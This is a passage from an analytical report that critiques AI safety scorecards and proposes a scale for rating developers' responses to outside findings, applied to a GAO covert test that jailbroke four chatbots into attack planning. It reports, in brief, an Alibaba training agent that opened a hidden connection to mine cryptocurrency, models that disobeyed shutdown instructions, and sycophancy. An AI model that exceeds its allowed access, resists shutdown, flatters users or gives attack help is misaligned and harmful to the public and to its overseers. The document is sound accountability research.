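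Wang and colleagues accepted only material that the companies had published by December 31, 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores through what they published. This makes the scoring consistent, but outsiders' evidence can't lower a score. If a company announced a program for receiving reports and journalists then showed that it ignored the reports, the company would keep its points.

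SaferAI, a nonprofit research organization, rates companies' published safety frameworks, in which they explain how they will manage severe risks. FLI's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four indicators: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them (including continuous monitoring) and governing the process (including disclosing incidents). FLI's own reviewers, not SaferAI, gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. These grades mainly reflect what the companies have written down, and a company can promise excellent monitoring in its framework without ever having reproduced an outsider's finding.

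AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, examines what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. FLI uses the site's record of the companies' technical safety research. In July 2026, FLI reported that the site was last updated on September 15, 2025, before the Grok image case and the attack on Hugging Face. The site is therefore more useful as a record of companies' earlier research than as a guide to their recent responses.

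OpenAI's 83.3% for its White House commitments and its C in FLI's index are compatible because they measure different things. The percentage is the share of promised practices for which OpenAI had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The C is a panel's opinion of OpenAI's safety practices in 2026, and the highest grade any company received was a C+.

### Having a policy for outside reports

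Three of the indicators used by Wan and colleagues concern policies for outside reports. A company gets a point for running a public *bug bounty*, a program that pays people who find flaws, if the program covers its main AI model. It can get another for clearly defining how outsiders can report flaws, and a third for disclosing its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. OpenAI scored where Anthropic didn't on only two of all the indicators, the bug bounty and a policy on keeping and deleting data, so Anthropic must have done at least as well as OpenAI on the reporting process and on legal action.

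Wang and colleagues used two indicators on outside reports to score whether companies offer bounties, contests or prizes, and whether they include AI systems in existing bug-bounty programs. OpenAI met both. The 16 companies averaged 34.4%, and eight met neither indicator, which means that three met both and five met one. The low scores surprised Wang and colleagues because a company that pays for reports has every reason to advertise it.

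Yes-or-no scores hide large differences between programs. The table uses the details that FLI collected.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Ways past its filters for harmful biology questions; security flaws | A jailbreak that gets GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions | Security flaws and abuse in its AI products, including harmful actions by AI | Ordinary security flaws; model behavior is out of scope |
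| Participation | Private program | By invitation or application, for two months | Open, with a few legal exceptions | Through the HackerOne platform |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Time to respond | Not specified | Not specified | "Promptly", with regular updates | Usually about a day to triage and three weeks to resolve |
| Publication by the finder | Restricted by a nondisclosure agreement | Restricted by a nondisclosure agreement | Allowed, with advance notice expected | Allowed once the report is closed, under HackerOne's rules |

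Anthropic offers the highest reward of the four but received no bug-bounty point from Wan and colleagues, probably because they required a public program and Anthropic's was private. FLI's entry for OpenAI omits the company's broader Safety Bug Bounty, so it doesn't show the full range of reports that OpenAI accepts.

The best program depends on what the finder wants. Someone looking for money might choose Anthropic's, while someone who wants to publish would do better with Google's. xAI's program has the clearest timetable but excludes the kind of behavior users complained about in the Grok image case. A scorecard that only recorded whether each company had a bug bounty would not show these differences.

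DeepSeek shows that a company with a poor reporting policy can still act quickly on a security finding. FLI found no public bug bounty at the company, and Wiz couldn't find a security contact, so its researchers sent mass emails and guessed the addresses of employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek would score zero for its reporting policy, but it secured its exposed database faster than most companies with good policies could.

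### Publishing what happened

A company can have a policy without publishing information about its incidents and fixes. Wan and colleagues include indicators for whether a company discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse. They also give a company one point for measuring and publishing the effect of the mitigations it added after the main stage of training, and another for releasing the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the measurement.

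The last two indicators are the most useful in either academic scorecard for judging a fix, because they require results instead of promises. But they cover a model's mitigations in general, so a company could get both points by publishing a full evaluation of how its model resists jailbreaks, without mentioning the jailbreak that an outsider had reported. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their safety evaluations, so even the general evidence is often weak.

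Credit for sharing information can also rest on weak evidence. In the White House scoring, all 16 companies received a point for joining a forum or other mechanism for sharing information, because all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-organized group. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the companies used the consortium to share private information with the government. They gave the separate point for such sharing only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models.

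FLI's indicator on serious incidents covers a company's public commitments, plans and past practice in reporting them to governments and other companies. A good record on this indicator would show that the company notifies the right people, but the company might still leave the flaw unfixed.

### Acting on a finding

Neither academic scorecard has an indicator for whether a company reproduced a reported flaw, fixed it or tested the fix. A company with a public bug bounty, a clear reporting process and a published promise not to sue researchers would get all three of Wan and colleagues' points for its policies, even if it ignored every report. It could also get both of Wang and colleagues' points.

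This is partly because the scorecards had other purposes. Wan and colleagues set out to measure transparency. Wang and colleagues set out to measure whether companies had kept particular promises, which included little about fixing problems. A high score on either does not prove that a company responds well to safety findings.

FLI considers corrective action, but mostly through news reports and companies' statements. A developer that quietly reproduces a researcher's finding, retrains its model and invites the researcher to retest it may get no credit, because there was never an incident for FLI to list. A better scorecard would start from a sample of outside findings and record what each company did about each one. That would take much more work than checking which policies a company has published, and the raters would need help from the researchers who reported the findings.

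### The case for scorecards

Scorecards let readers compare companies on the same questions, which can reveal weak excuses. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the transparency index and disclosed information on six indicators that no other company met, so a competitor that claims it can't disclose the same information has to explain why IBM could.

Ratings also put some pressure on companies. According to Wan and colleagues, companies that took part in the 2024 edition disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, companies could challenge their first scores. They clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 indicators each, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. Some of that increase came from information the researchers had missed rather than from new disclosures, but the corrections still gave the public better information.

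Scorecards put limited pressure on companies. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in 2025, and only seven submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. The five Frontier Model Forum members in their index all scored near the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies try to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to seek high ones. If that is right, a scorecard may push the lowest-scoring companies to improve but have little effect on the rest.

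Perhaps the best argument for scorecards is that they create a public record. Anyone who compares the 2024 and 2025 editions can see that AI21 Labs disclosed its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in the first but not the second. Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their scores with reasons and sources. FLI published its grading sheets and the companies' survey replies. A reader who distrusts the grades can still use this evidence, which is usually more helpful than the grade for judging the response to a specific finding.

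### Where ratings can mislead

All of these scorecards depend heavily on what companies disclose. A company that handles external reports well but doesn't disclose how can receive the same score as one that discards them. FLI concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and they attribute the difference partly to effort. A transparency score can therefore reflect how much time a company's policy staff had to answer questions.

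Scorecards also depend on reviewers' judgments, which can differ. Even with yes-or-no indicators, Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, partly because the White House commitments were vague. FLI keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether an average of C means that everyone chose C or that half chose B and half chose D.

The choice of indicators also reflects the raters' views. FLI's ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company completed FLI's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could have good reasons for rejecting the statement and still take outside findings seriously. The two academic scorecards are also not fully independent of each other, since Klyman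 and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. Klyman and Longpre, who also worked on the transparency index, had earlier proposed bug bounties and safe harbors for AI research. Their preference for those measures is reasonable, but agreement between the scorecards adds little support for it.

A company can lose points for being candid. OpenAI told FLI that outside testers had finished their work only after the model was widely used inside the company. FLI then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. The advice is good, but Google DeepMind, which didn't specify when its outside tests took place, didn't receive it. If companies notice this pattern, they may give vaguer answers next time.

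Scorecards don't always penalize a company for an incident it reports itself. Alibaba researchers reported in a paper that during training, an AI agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. FLI's reviewers noted the incident but said Alibaba had "properly addressed it". Separate scores for the incident and the response would make this credit visible and give companies a reason to report problems that nobody else has found.

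Ratings also go out of date quickly. FLI's cut-off came more than a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The White House scoring ends in 2024. The transparency index rated OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4, and both companies have since replaced those as their leading models. A grade is best read alongside the date of its evidence.

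Changes to a scorecard's questions or companies make its editions harder to compare. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency. But they had also made some questions stricter, replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and kept only nine unchanged. They also added companies, including xAI, which tied for the lowest score. Some companies did become less open, as AI21 Labs' missing figures show, but readers can't tell from the average how much of the drop came from this and how much from harder questions. FLI kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition, so its overall grades are easier to compare over time. Its Current Harms grades are less comparable because both new indicators are in that domain.

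### How companies reply to the ratings

Several companies gave Wan and colleagues reasons for not taking part in the transparency index. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. The results count against the third reason, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. Those customers may want different information than the public does, but serving them evidently doesn't prevent a company from disclosing a lot.

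Companies that took part could contest individual scores. Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores, with a written justification for every indicator, and allowed a week for a first reply. Many companies followed up with long email exchanges or meetings. This process gives developers a fair chance to correct errors, but it also gives more influence to companies with the staff to keep arguing.

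The four steps in FLI's method are choosing indicators, choosing companies, collecting evidence and grading. Companies can contribute through the survey, but they have no separate step for disputing a draft grade. Some of the replies quoted in the grading sheets suggest that one would be useful. For example, Google responded to the lawsuits by saying that Character.AI is a separate company, which also bears on whether the case belongs in Google DeepMind's entry. The family that filed the first lawsuit argued that Google had contributed money, staff and technology to Character.AI. Even if that is true, the case reveals little about how Google handles reports about Gemini.

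A Meta spokesperson accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherrypicking" documents in a lawsuit about children's access to romantic and sexual chatbots. A jury later found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. FLI also records that Meta had tried to keep AI chatbots out of the trial. The verdict is serious evidence about Meta's conduct, but it may not settle every allegation about the chatbots. FLI could ask each company to comment on its entry before grading and print the reply beside it, as CERT/CC does with vendors' statements. Reviewers could then reject weak excuses and remove incidents listed under the wrong company.

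## Turning the evidence into a rating

Scorecards rate whole companies, so they don't show how well a developer responded to a particular finding. The method below rates one developer's response to one finding. If the same jailbreak works on four companies' models, each company gets a separate rating, because one may fix the problem while another ignores it. The method is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has yet tested it on a large set of cases.

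Raters score reproduction, disclosure, mitigation and tracking separately on the 0-to-3 evidence scale. They do this 30 and 90 days after the developer receives the report, and again at the developer's next major release. If the finder published without telling the developer, the count starts on the day of publication. Setting the dates in advance prevents raters from picking a moment when the developer looks unusually good or bad. Thirty days is long enough to reproduce and contain most problems, and 90 days is Project Zero's usual deadline for a patch. The next major release is the first chance to see whether the fix lasted. If none appears within a year, raters should assess the version then in use.

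### How two US agencies record replies

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends safety changes to companies and public bodies. It has no regulatory authority (PBS, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*), but it publishes a rating of each recipient's response. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the rating categories, and these are the most useful for AI.

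| Status | When NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | Automatically, when it issues the recommendation |
| Open, response received | A reply has arrived, but the board hasn't approved an evaluation of it |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans an action that would comply once completed |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is acting too slowly, and the board wants it to think again |
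| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has completed an action that complies |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees, and more discussion wouldn't change its position |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient rejected the recommendation for reasons the board accepts |
| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation |

NTSB can close a recommendation even if the problem remains unsolved. In 2025, it closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to its *Safety Recommendations*.

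In February 2020, NTSB changed Tesla's status on a safety recommendation from "await response" to "unacceptable response". NTSB had made the recommendation in 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. It asked six carmakers to find better ways to detect inattentive drivers while a car is partly driving itself. The other five replied. Tesla never answered officially, but it made Autopilot warn drivers sooner when it didn't detect their hands on the wheel. At 90 mph, a car could still travel for 10 seconds, or a quarter of a mile, before the first warning, which NTSB thought was probably too slow to prevent most crashes.

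NTSB examined the change Tesla had made even though Tesla hadn't formally replied. AI raters should likewise examine a fix that a developer makes without telling the finder. But Tesla had been listed as "await response" for more than two years, and that label doesn't distinguish a recipient that is a week late from one that is years late. In October 2021, after the status had changed, NTSB's chair was still complaining to Tesla's chief executive about the company's "inaction", according to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over 'Inaction' on Safety Upgrades* (2021).

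The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a simpler system. A recommendation stays open until GAO closes it as implemented or not implemented, according to GAO's *Recommendations*. Under each one, GAO records whether the agency agreed and what it has done since.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) shows why it helps to record agreement and action separately. The Department of Defense agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. All 13 were still open in the March 2026 update because the agencies that had agreed had only made plans. The Navy had rejected a recommendation to require testers to gather continuing feedback from users, but it planned to change its manual to recommend inviting fleet representatives onto its testing teams. GAO recorded that plan, noted that the Navy had given no completion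 date, and kept the recommendation open.

### What carries over to AI

AI raters can copy most of this record-keeping. They should record whether the developer agrees with the finding, but give no credit for agreement alone. They should treat a promised fix as a plan until it exists, and expect the plan to have a date. Similarly, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, rates a planned action as acceptable only if the recipient of its recommendation supplies a written timetable.

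Raters can also use NTSB's method for closing outdated recommendations. In spring 2026, NTSB replaced several older recommendations on partly automated driving with new ones, closing three of the old ones as "unacceptable action/superseded" and two as "acceptable action/superseded", so the verdict on each remained visible. When a developer retires a model, raters should close the case in the same way and keep the last scores. Otherwise the developer could erase a poor record by releasing a new model.

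The legal duty to reply doesn't carry over to AI developers. When GAO makes a recommendation to a federal agency, the agency's head must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*. GAO can't force the agency to act, but Congress can hold hearings or change the law. Some federal agencies must also respond to NTSB by law, including the one for pipelines and hazardous materials, according to PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations*. NTSB has to ask companies for a reply, and it told Ford that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days" (NTSB, 2026).

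NTSB also has better evidence than most AI raters can get. Its investigators could read the crashed Tesla's driving data, while a private rater usually has only public documents and an ordinary user account. Private raters can use NTSB's categories, but their verdicts will be only as persuasive as the evidence they publish.

### What each score requires

The examples in this table are invented. They show what would earn each score for a finding that a model gives harmful answers.

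| Score | Reproduction | Disclosure | Mitigation | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sign of a test, or evidence that disproves the claimed result | No notice, or one that the evidence contradicts | No sign of a change, or retests that contradict the claimed fix | No sign that anyone tested the new model for the problem |
| 1 | "We confirmed the issue" | "We have informed those affected" | "We have added safeguards" | "Our new model is safer" |
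| 2 | 12 failures in 50 runs, with the version, settings and scoring rule | A dated notice listing the affected versions, action taken and remaining risk | Failure rates on unseen variants before and after the change, with the test method | Both models' failure rates on the same test, with the method |
| 3 | An outsider repeats the runs and gets a similar rate | An outsider checks the notice against the report and the developer's records | An outsider attacks the repaired model with new requests and confirms the improvement | An outsider repeats the comparison on the new model |

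Raters should judge the response against the finding, even if the developer's claim is narrower. In the Grok image case, xAI announced restrictions on what Grok's account on X would produce. That might score a 1 for mitigation if the finding had concerned only that account. But the finding was that Grok made sexualized images of real people without their consent. Reuters' second round of tests showed that it still did, so the mitigation score is 0.

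The scale measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the improvement. A developer that carefully documents a drop in harmful answers from 22% to 15% can earn a 2 even though the fix is weak. Raters should therefore put the result beside the score, as in "2 (15% of variants still fail)".

Applied to two cases from earlier sections, the method gives these profiles:

| Case and date | Reproduction | Disclosure | Mitigation | Tracking |
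|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o flattery, at 90 days | 1: admitted the behavior but gave no failure rates | 2: published a dated account of the update, its suspected cause and the rollback | 1: rolled back the update but didn't publish how much sycophancy remained | Not applicable: no major release yet |
| xAI, Grok images, at 30 days | 1: acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" but gave no test results | 1: announced restrictions without explaining the failure | 0: Reuters still obtained the images | Not applicable: no major release yet |

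Some of these scores are debatable. A stricter rater might give OpenAI a 1 for disclosure, because its account didn't measure the remaining risk. The same rater might give xAI a 0 for reproduction, because the chatbot itself may have written the post about lapses.

### When no number fits

A 0 means the raters looked where evidence should have been and found none, or found that the evidence contradicted the developer. "Not assessable" means something outside the developer's control prevented them from looking. For example, a law may keep an incident report confidential, or the finder may refuse to release the requests needed for a retest. Giving a 0 in such a case would penalize the developer for somebody else's decision.

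Developers could abuse the "not assessable" mark by keeping everything secret. If a developer could safely publish its failure rates but chooses not to, the score should be 0 or 1, depending on whether it has made any claim. The NTSB is stricter. It told Ford that it publishes all correspondence about its recommendations and would treat a reply marked confidential as no reply. That rule would be too strict for AI findings that involve weapons instructions.

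"Not applicable" means there is nothing to rate. It applies to tracking before a new release, and to both mitigation and tracking after a well-supported rebuttal. A developer that shows with enough trials that the behavior doesn't occur at the reported rate has nothing to fix, and earns a 2 for reproduction, or a 3 if an outsider confirms the result. A bare denial earns only a 1, and the developer still needs to mitigate the behavior.

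This rule resembles the NTSB's "reconsidered" status, which requires the board to agree with the recipient's reasons. But the NTSB also uses that status when the recommended action would be ineffective or create other problems. An AI developer that objects to a fix on these grounds has not refuted the finding. Users are still exposed to the flaw, so raters should score mitigation as usual and print the developer's reasons beside the score.

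A rebuttal may also address only part of a finding. Google DeepMind's experiments gave good reasons to doubt that Palisade's shutdown results showed a survival drive, but they confirmed that models sometimes disobey shutdown instructions. Raters should split such a finding in two and waive mitigation only for the part the developer has refuted.

Even an accepted rebuttal needs a review date, because later evidence can overturn it. Tesla told NTSB that Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control. NTSB rejected that argument in 2020. In April 2024, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an Autopilot investigation covering about 2 million cars (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2024). NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and said the gap had led to avoidable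 crashes (The Washington Times, 2024). If NTSB had accepted Tesla's argument in 2020 and never reviewed it, the 2024 findings would not have changed Tesla's status.

### Why a total misleads

Suppose two developers receive the same finding and have these scores after their next major release:

| | Reproduction | Disclosure | Mitigation | Tracking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
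| Developer B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Developer A has confirmed and disclosed the problem but has not fixed it. Developer B has said little about the original problem but has documented a fix and tested it on the new model. A user would probably be safer with B's product, while a researcher trying to understand the flaw would learn more from A.

The four scores can form 256 profiles, 44 of which total 6. Ten of those 44 have a 0 for mitigation and another ten have a 3, so a reader can infer almost nothing from a total of 6 about whether anyone has fixed the model.

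Weighting the scores doesn't solve this, because B wins by 8 to 6 if mitigation counts double and A wins by 9 to 7 if reproduction does. Adding scores also assumes that the step from an assertion to a documented result is worth as much as the step from a documented result to an outside check, and nothing in the scale supports that.

Totals are especially unfair to developers that refute a finding. A developer that disproves a finding, publishes the evidence and has an outsider confirm both can score 3 for reproduction and 3 for disclosure, with the other two scores not applicable. Its total is 6, the same as developer A's, although A has left a real flaw in its product. Averaging only the applicable scores would fix this example, but it would encourage developers to get their weakest scores declared not applicable.

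There is still a good case for a single number. A hospital that compares five chatbots, each with 20 findings, would have to read 100 profiles containing 400 scores. Few buyers will do that, and the rest may rely on reputation or advertising. A profile also lets a company quote its best score and ignore the others. Anyone who reads a profile still has to decide which scores matter most, and a published formula at least makes that choice visible.

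These are good arguments for a summary, but it doesn't have to be a total score. Raters could set a minimum standard for responses to severe findings and report how often each developer met it, for example "met the minimum in 7 of 9 severe cases". The hospital would get a short answer, and a developer couldn't make up for an unfixed flaw with a good press release. Raters should give both numbers, because researchers test some developers much more often than others.

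### A minimum for severe findings

A finding is severe if the behavior could plausibly contribute to death, serious injury or sexual exploitation, or could cause comparable harm on a large scale. Raters should decide this before they look at the developer's response. The proposed minimum rises over time:

| Date | Reproduction | Disclosure | Mitigation | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | 1 | 1, with temporary containment in place | Not applicable |
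| 90 days | 2 | 2 | 2 | Not applicable |
| Next major release | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the next release comes before day 90, the developer should meet the tracking requirement at release and the other requirements on their usual dates. A developer that rebuts a severe finding needs to score 2 for reproduction at first and 3 by the next major release, because a mistaken rebuttal would leave people exposed to serious harm.

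The fix also has to work. Before seeing the results, raters should set the highest failure rate they would accept on unseen variants. If they choose 1%, the developer needs about 300 runs without a failure on independently chosen variants, by the rule of three. A developer with a few failures could still pass, but would need more runs.

Developers A and B would both miss this minimum at their next release, but they have different work to do, which their identical totals did not show. A needs to fix its model, and B needs to publish its evidence about the original problem and let an outsider check the repair.

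The person who found a flaw will often be willing to check the repair, and checking a single repair can be quick, so requiring an outside check may be less harsh on small developers than it seems. If a developer offers suitable access and nobody accepts, raters should publish that fact and call the result undetermined rather than failed.

### Safeguards for the raters

Raters should publish their criteria before they collect evidence, including what each score means, when they will rate and what counts as severe. If a case shows that a rule is bad, they should change the rule for future cases and show how the change would have affected past ones. They should also disclose any ties to the developer or the finder, because raters need to be as independent as other outside checkers.

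Two people should score each case without seeing each other's answers. Their raw rate of agreement can be deceptive, because two raters who give mostly zeros will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose the raters each score four parts of each of 25 cases, and agree on 80 of the 100 scores. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each score.

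| Score | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.69. The raters achieved 69% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is substantial by a common rule of thumb. If both raters had instead given a 0 in 90% of cases and a 1 in the rest, chance alone would have produced 82% agreement. An observed agreement of 80% would then give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

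Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 3 the same as one between 1 and 2. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily, so it suits this scale better. Neither shows that the raters are right, since two people can misread a vague rule in the same way. Raters should calculate kappa from their first scores, before discussing them, and publish both scores wherever they differed. A third rater can then choose the final score and explain the choice.

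Both the developer and the finder should be able to correct facts before publication. GAO's procedure is a good model. GAO meets the agency it is reviewing to confirm the key facts, then usually allows 7 to 30 days for comments on a draft. An agency that disagrees must submit any supporting documents with its comments so that GAO can verify them. GAO then publishes the disagreement along with its own position. AI raters could allow 14 days on the same terms. The developer could correct a wrong version number or submit missing test results, but it shouldn't be able to veto the score.

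Raters should publish the evidence for every score and describe anything they had to withhold. When new evidence changes a score, they should add a dated entry and leave the old entry in place. If a developer documents a fix on day 100, its 90-day score for mitigation stays the same, and the new entry shows that the fix arrived ten days late.

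## Applying the criteria to the GAO test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks in the United States. All four eventually gave them information an attacker could use. GAO dated its report on the test October 16, 2026, and released it on November 18 as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814). The report includes written replies from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

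### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used platforms, then randomly assigned two to a scenario about an explosive attack meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these names cover several models, so the list doesn't show which versions failed.

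Safeguards on every platform resisted at some point, but the investigators bypassed them and got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO did not publish the prompts, how the investigators bypassed the safeguards, or which platforms produced each plan. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) quotes Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, describing a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release the work.

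GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions some errors in the plans, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date that didn't match any scheduled event. GAO changed some of its checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, which is a weaker standard than whether the attack would have succeeded.

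One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, which does little good if the user has already copied the answers. GAO couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

### What the limits undermine

GAO tested each platform once. A single success shows that a determined user can get past the safeguards, which is GAO's main claim, but it is weak evidence of how often such a user would succeed. If the true success rate were 5%, one attempt in 20 would still work, so one success in one attempt rules out only rates below about 5% at the usual 95% confidence. Four successes in four attempts on the same chatbot would have ruled out rates below about 47%, since 0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05. GAO's four successes can't be combined this way because they came from four different products.

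The small sample is a poor reason for a developer to do nothing, because the possible harm is severe enough that much weaker evidence would justify an investigation.

Readers also can't use the test to rank the chatbots. A platform that produced a better plan may have had an easier scenario. Even the two platforms given the same scenario had only one test each, so luck or the investigators' choices could explain any difference between them. This limit matters to a business choosing between Claude and Gemini, but it doesn't excuse either developer, because each product failed its own test.

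GAO did not match the platforms to the detailed results, so outsiders cannot tell which company suspended the account or which safeguards failed first. But GAO named all four products and said that all four had failed, so it is clear that each company has a problem.

The most important limit is that GAO had no control group using ordinary web search. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as writing that plans that "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI. GAO also said that the details weren't novel and that many were on the internet. It timed its investigators using the chatbots but timed no one doing the same work without them, so the time saved is an estimate. Anthropic made this point in its reply.

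### Anthropic and the advantage over web search

Anthropic wrote that it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. It did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked GAO for any further detail it could share "so that we can reproduce the results" and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

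Anthropic objected mainly that GAO had not measured *uplift*, which is how much more a user can do with a tool than without it. It also objected to comparisons between platforms tested on different scenarios. GAO agreed that its test did not support such comparisons, captured a single point in time and had too few trials for statistical significance. It also accepted that a controlled comparison with web search would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

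Anthropic is right about uplift. To measure it, researchers could recruit people with similar skills and give half a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, with the same time limit. Experts could then score each plan without knowing which group wrote it. If the two groups did equally well, fixing the chatbots would probably prevent few attacks. The participants would need to include beginners, because GAO's investigators drew on their own experience and outside sources as well as the chatbots' answers.

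However, the lack of a control group affects the severity of the finding, not its truth. A chatbot that helps plan a bombing has a flaw even if the same facts are in a library. GAO also argued that the platforms could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up, which would be another form of uplift that GAO did not measure. Anthropic could run its own uplift study without GAO's transcripts.

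Anthropic also said that it uses several layers of safeguards because any one of them can fail. This is sensible, but GAO tested the products as customers receive them, with those layers in place. It would be useful to know whether a later layer, such as account monitoring, would have caught the investigator in time. The only suspension GAO recorded came too late to affect the test, and it is unclear whether Anthropic was the company responsible. Anthropic has since added further protections, according to IBTimes UK.

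### OpenAI and the source of the details

OpenAI welcomed GAO's work and said ChatGPT had refused many of the requests or answered them more safely. It objected that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis.

The question is fair because the investigators did use all of these sources. If an investigator supplied the hardest part of a plan, ChatGPT contributed less than the finished plan suggests. In response, GAO pointed to further information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. GAO's summary table shows that all four platforms suggested a method of attack, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four suggested a location and three suggested timing. The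 chatbots therefore made some of the main choices, but the table does not show who supplied the technical details. GAO could safely publish how many elements of each plan came from the chatbot, the investigators and other sources.

OpenAI's own policy also weakens this objection. The company told GAO that its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. Under that rule, ChatGPT should refuse to help with an attack even if the user already has most of the plan.

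OpenAI acknowledged that three of ChatGPT's responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325 responses it reviewed, the failure rate was about 0.9%. That rate is a poor measure of risk here because an attacker needs only one usable plan and may be able to assemble it from answers that each look acceptable.

Walsh described a similar disagreement with a company he did not name. It had told GAO that of more than 300 prompts, a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something safer. The number of prompts is close to OpenAI's, but that doesn't prove it was the same company. Walsh replied that the investigators still got the information they wanted. The company counted individual responses, while GAO judged the result of the whole test. Both assessments can be accurate, but GAO's is closer to what matters for public safety.

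### The replay on GPT-6 Astra

Of the four developers, only OpenAI reported testing the original requests on a newer model. It reran the requests behind the 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported that Astra generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. According to FedScoop, OpenAI said Astra refused the prompts that had led to the three bad responses. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI ran this test itself and that GAO's report contains no independent verification of it.

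A replay is the right first step because it changes the model and keeps the requests the same, and Google and SpaceXAI offered nothing comparable. But GAO's investigators tried something else whenever a chatbot refused, rather than working from a fixed list, and they would have done the same with Astra. The replay tests whether the approach that worked on the old model still works, but it is weak evidence of whether the investigators could have found another.

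Suppose an investigator tries 48 approaches, one every 15 minutes for 12 hours. If each has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 62%. Astra could therefore refuse all the old requests and still be more likely than not to fail a repeat of GAO's test. Account suspensions could lower that chance by stopping the investigator early, so a retest should leave them on.

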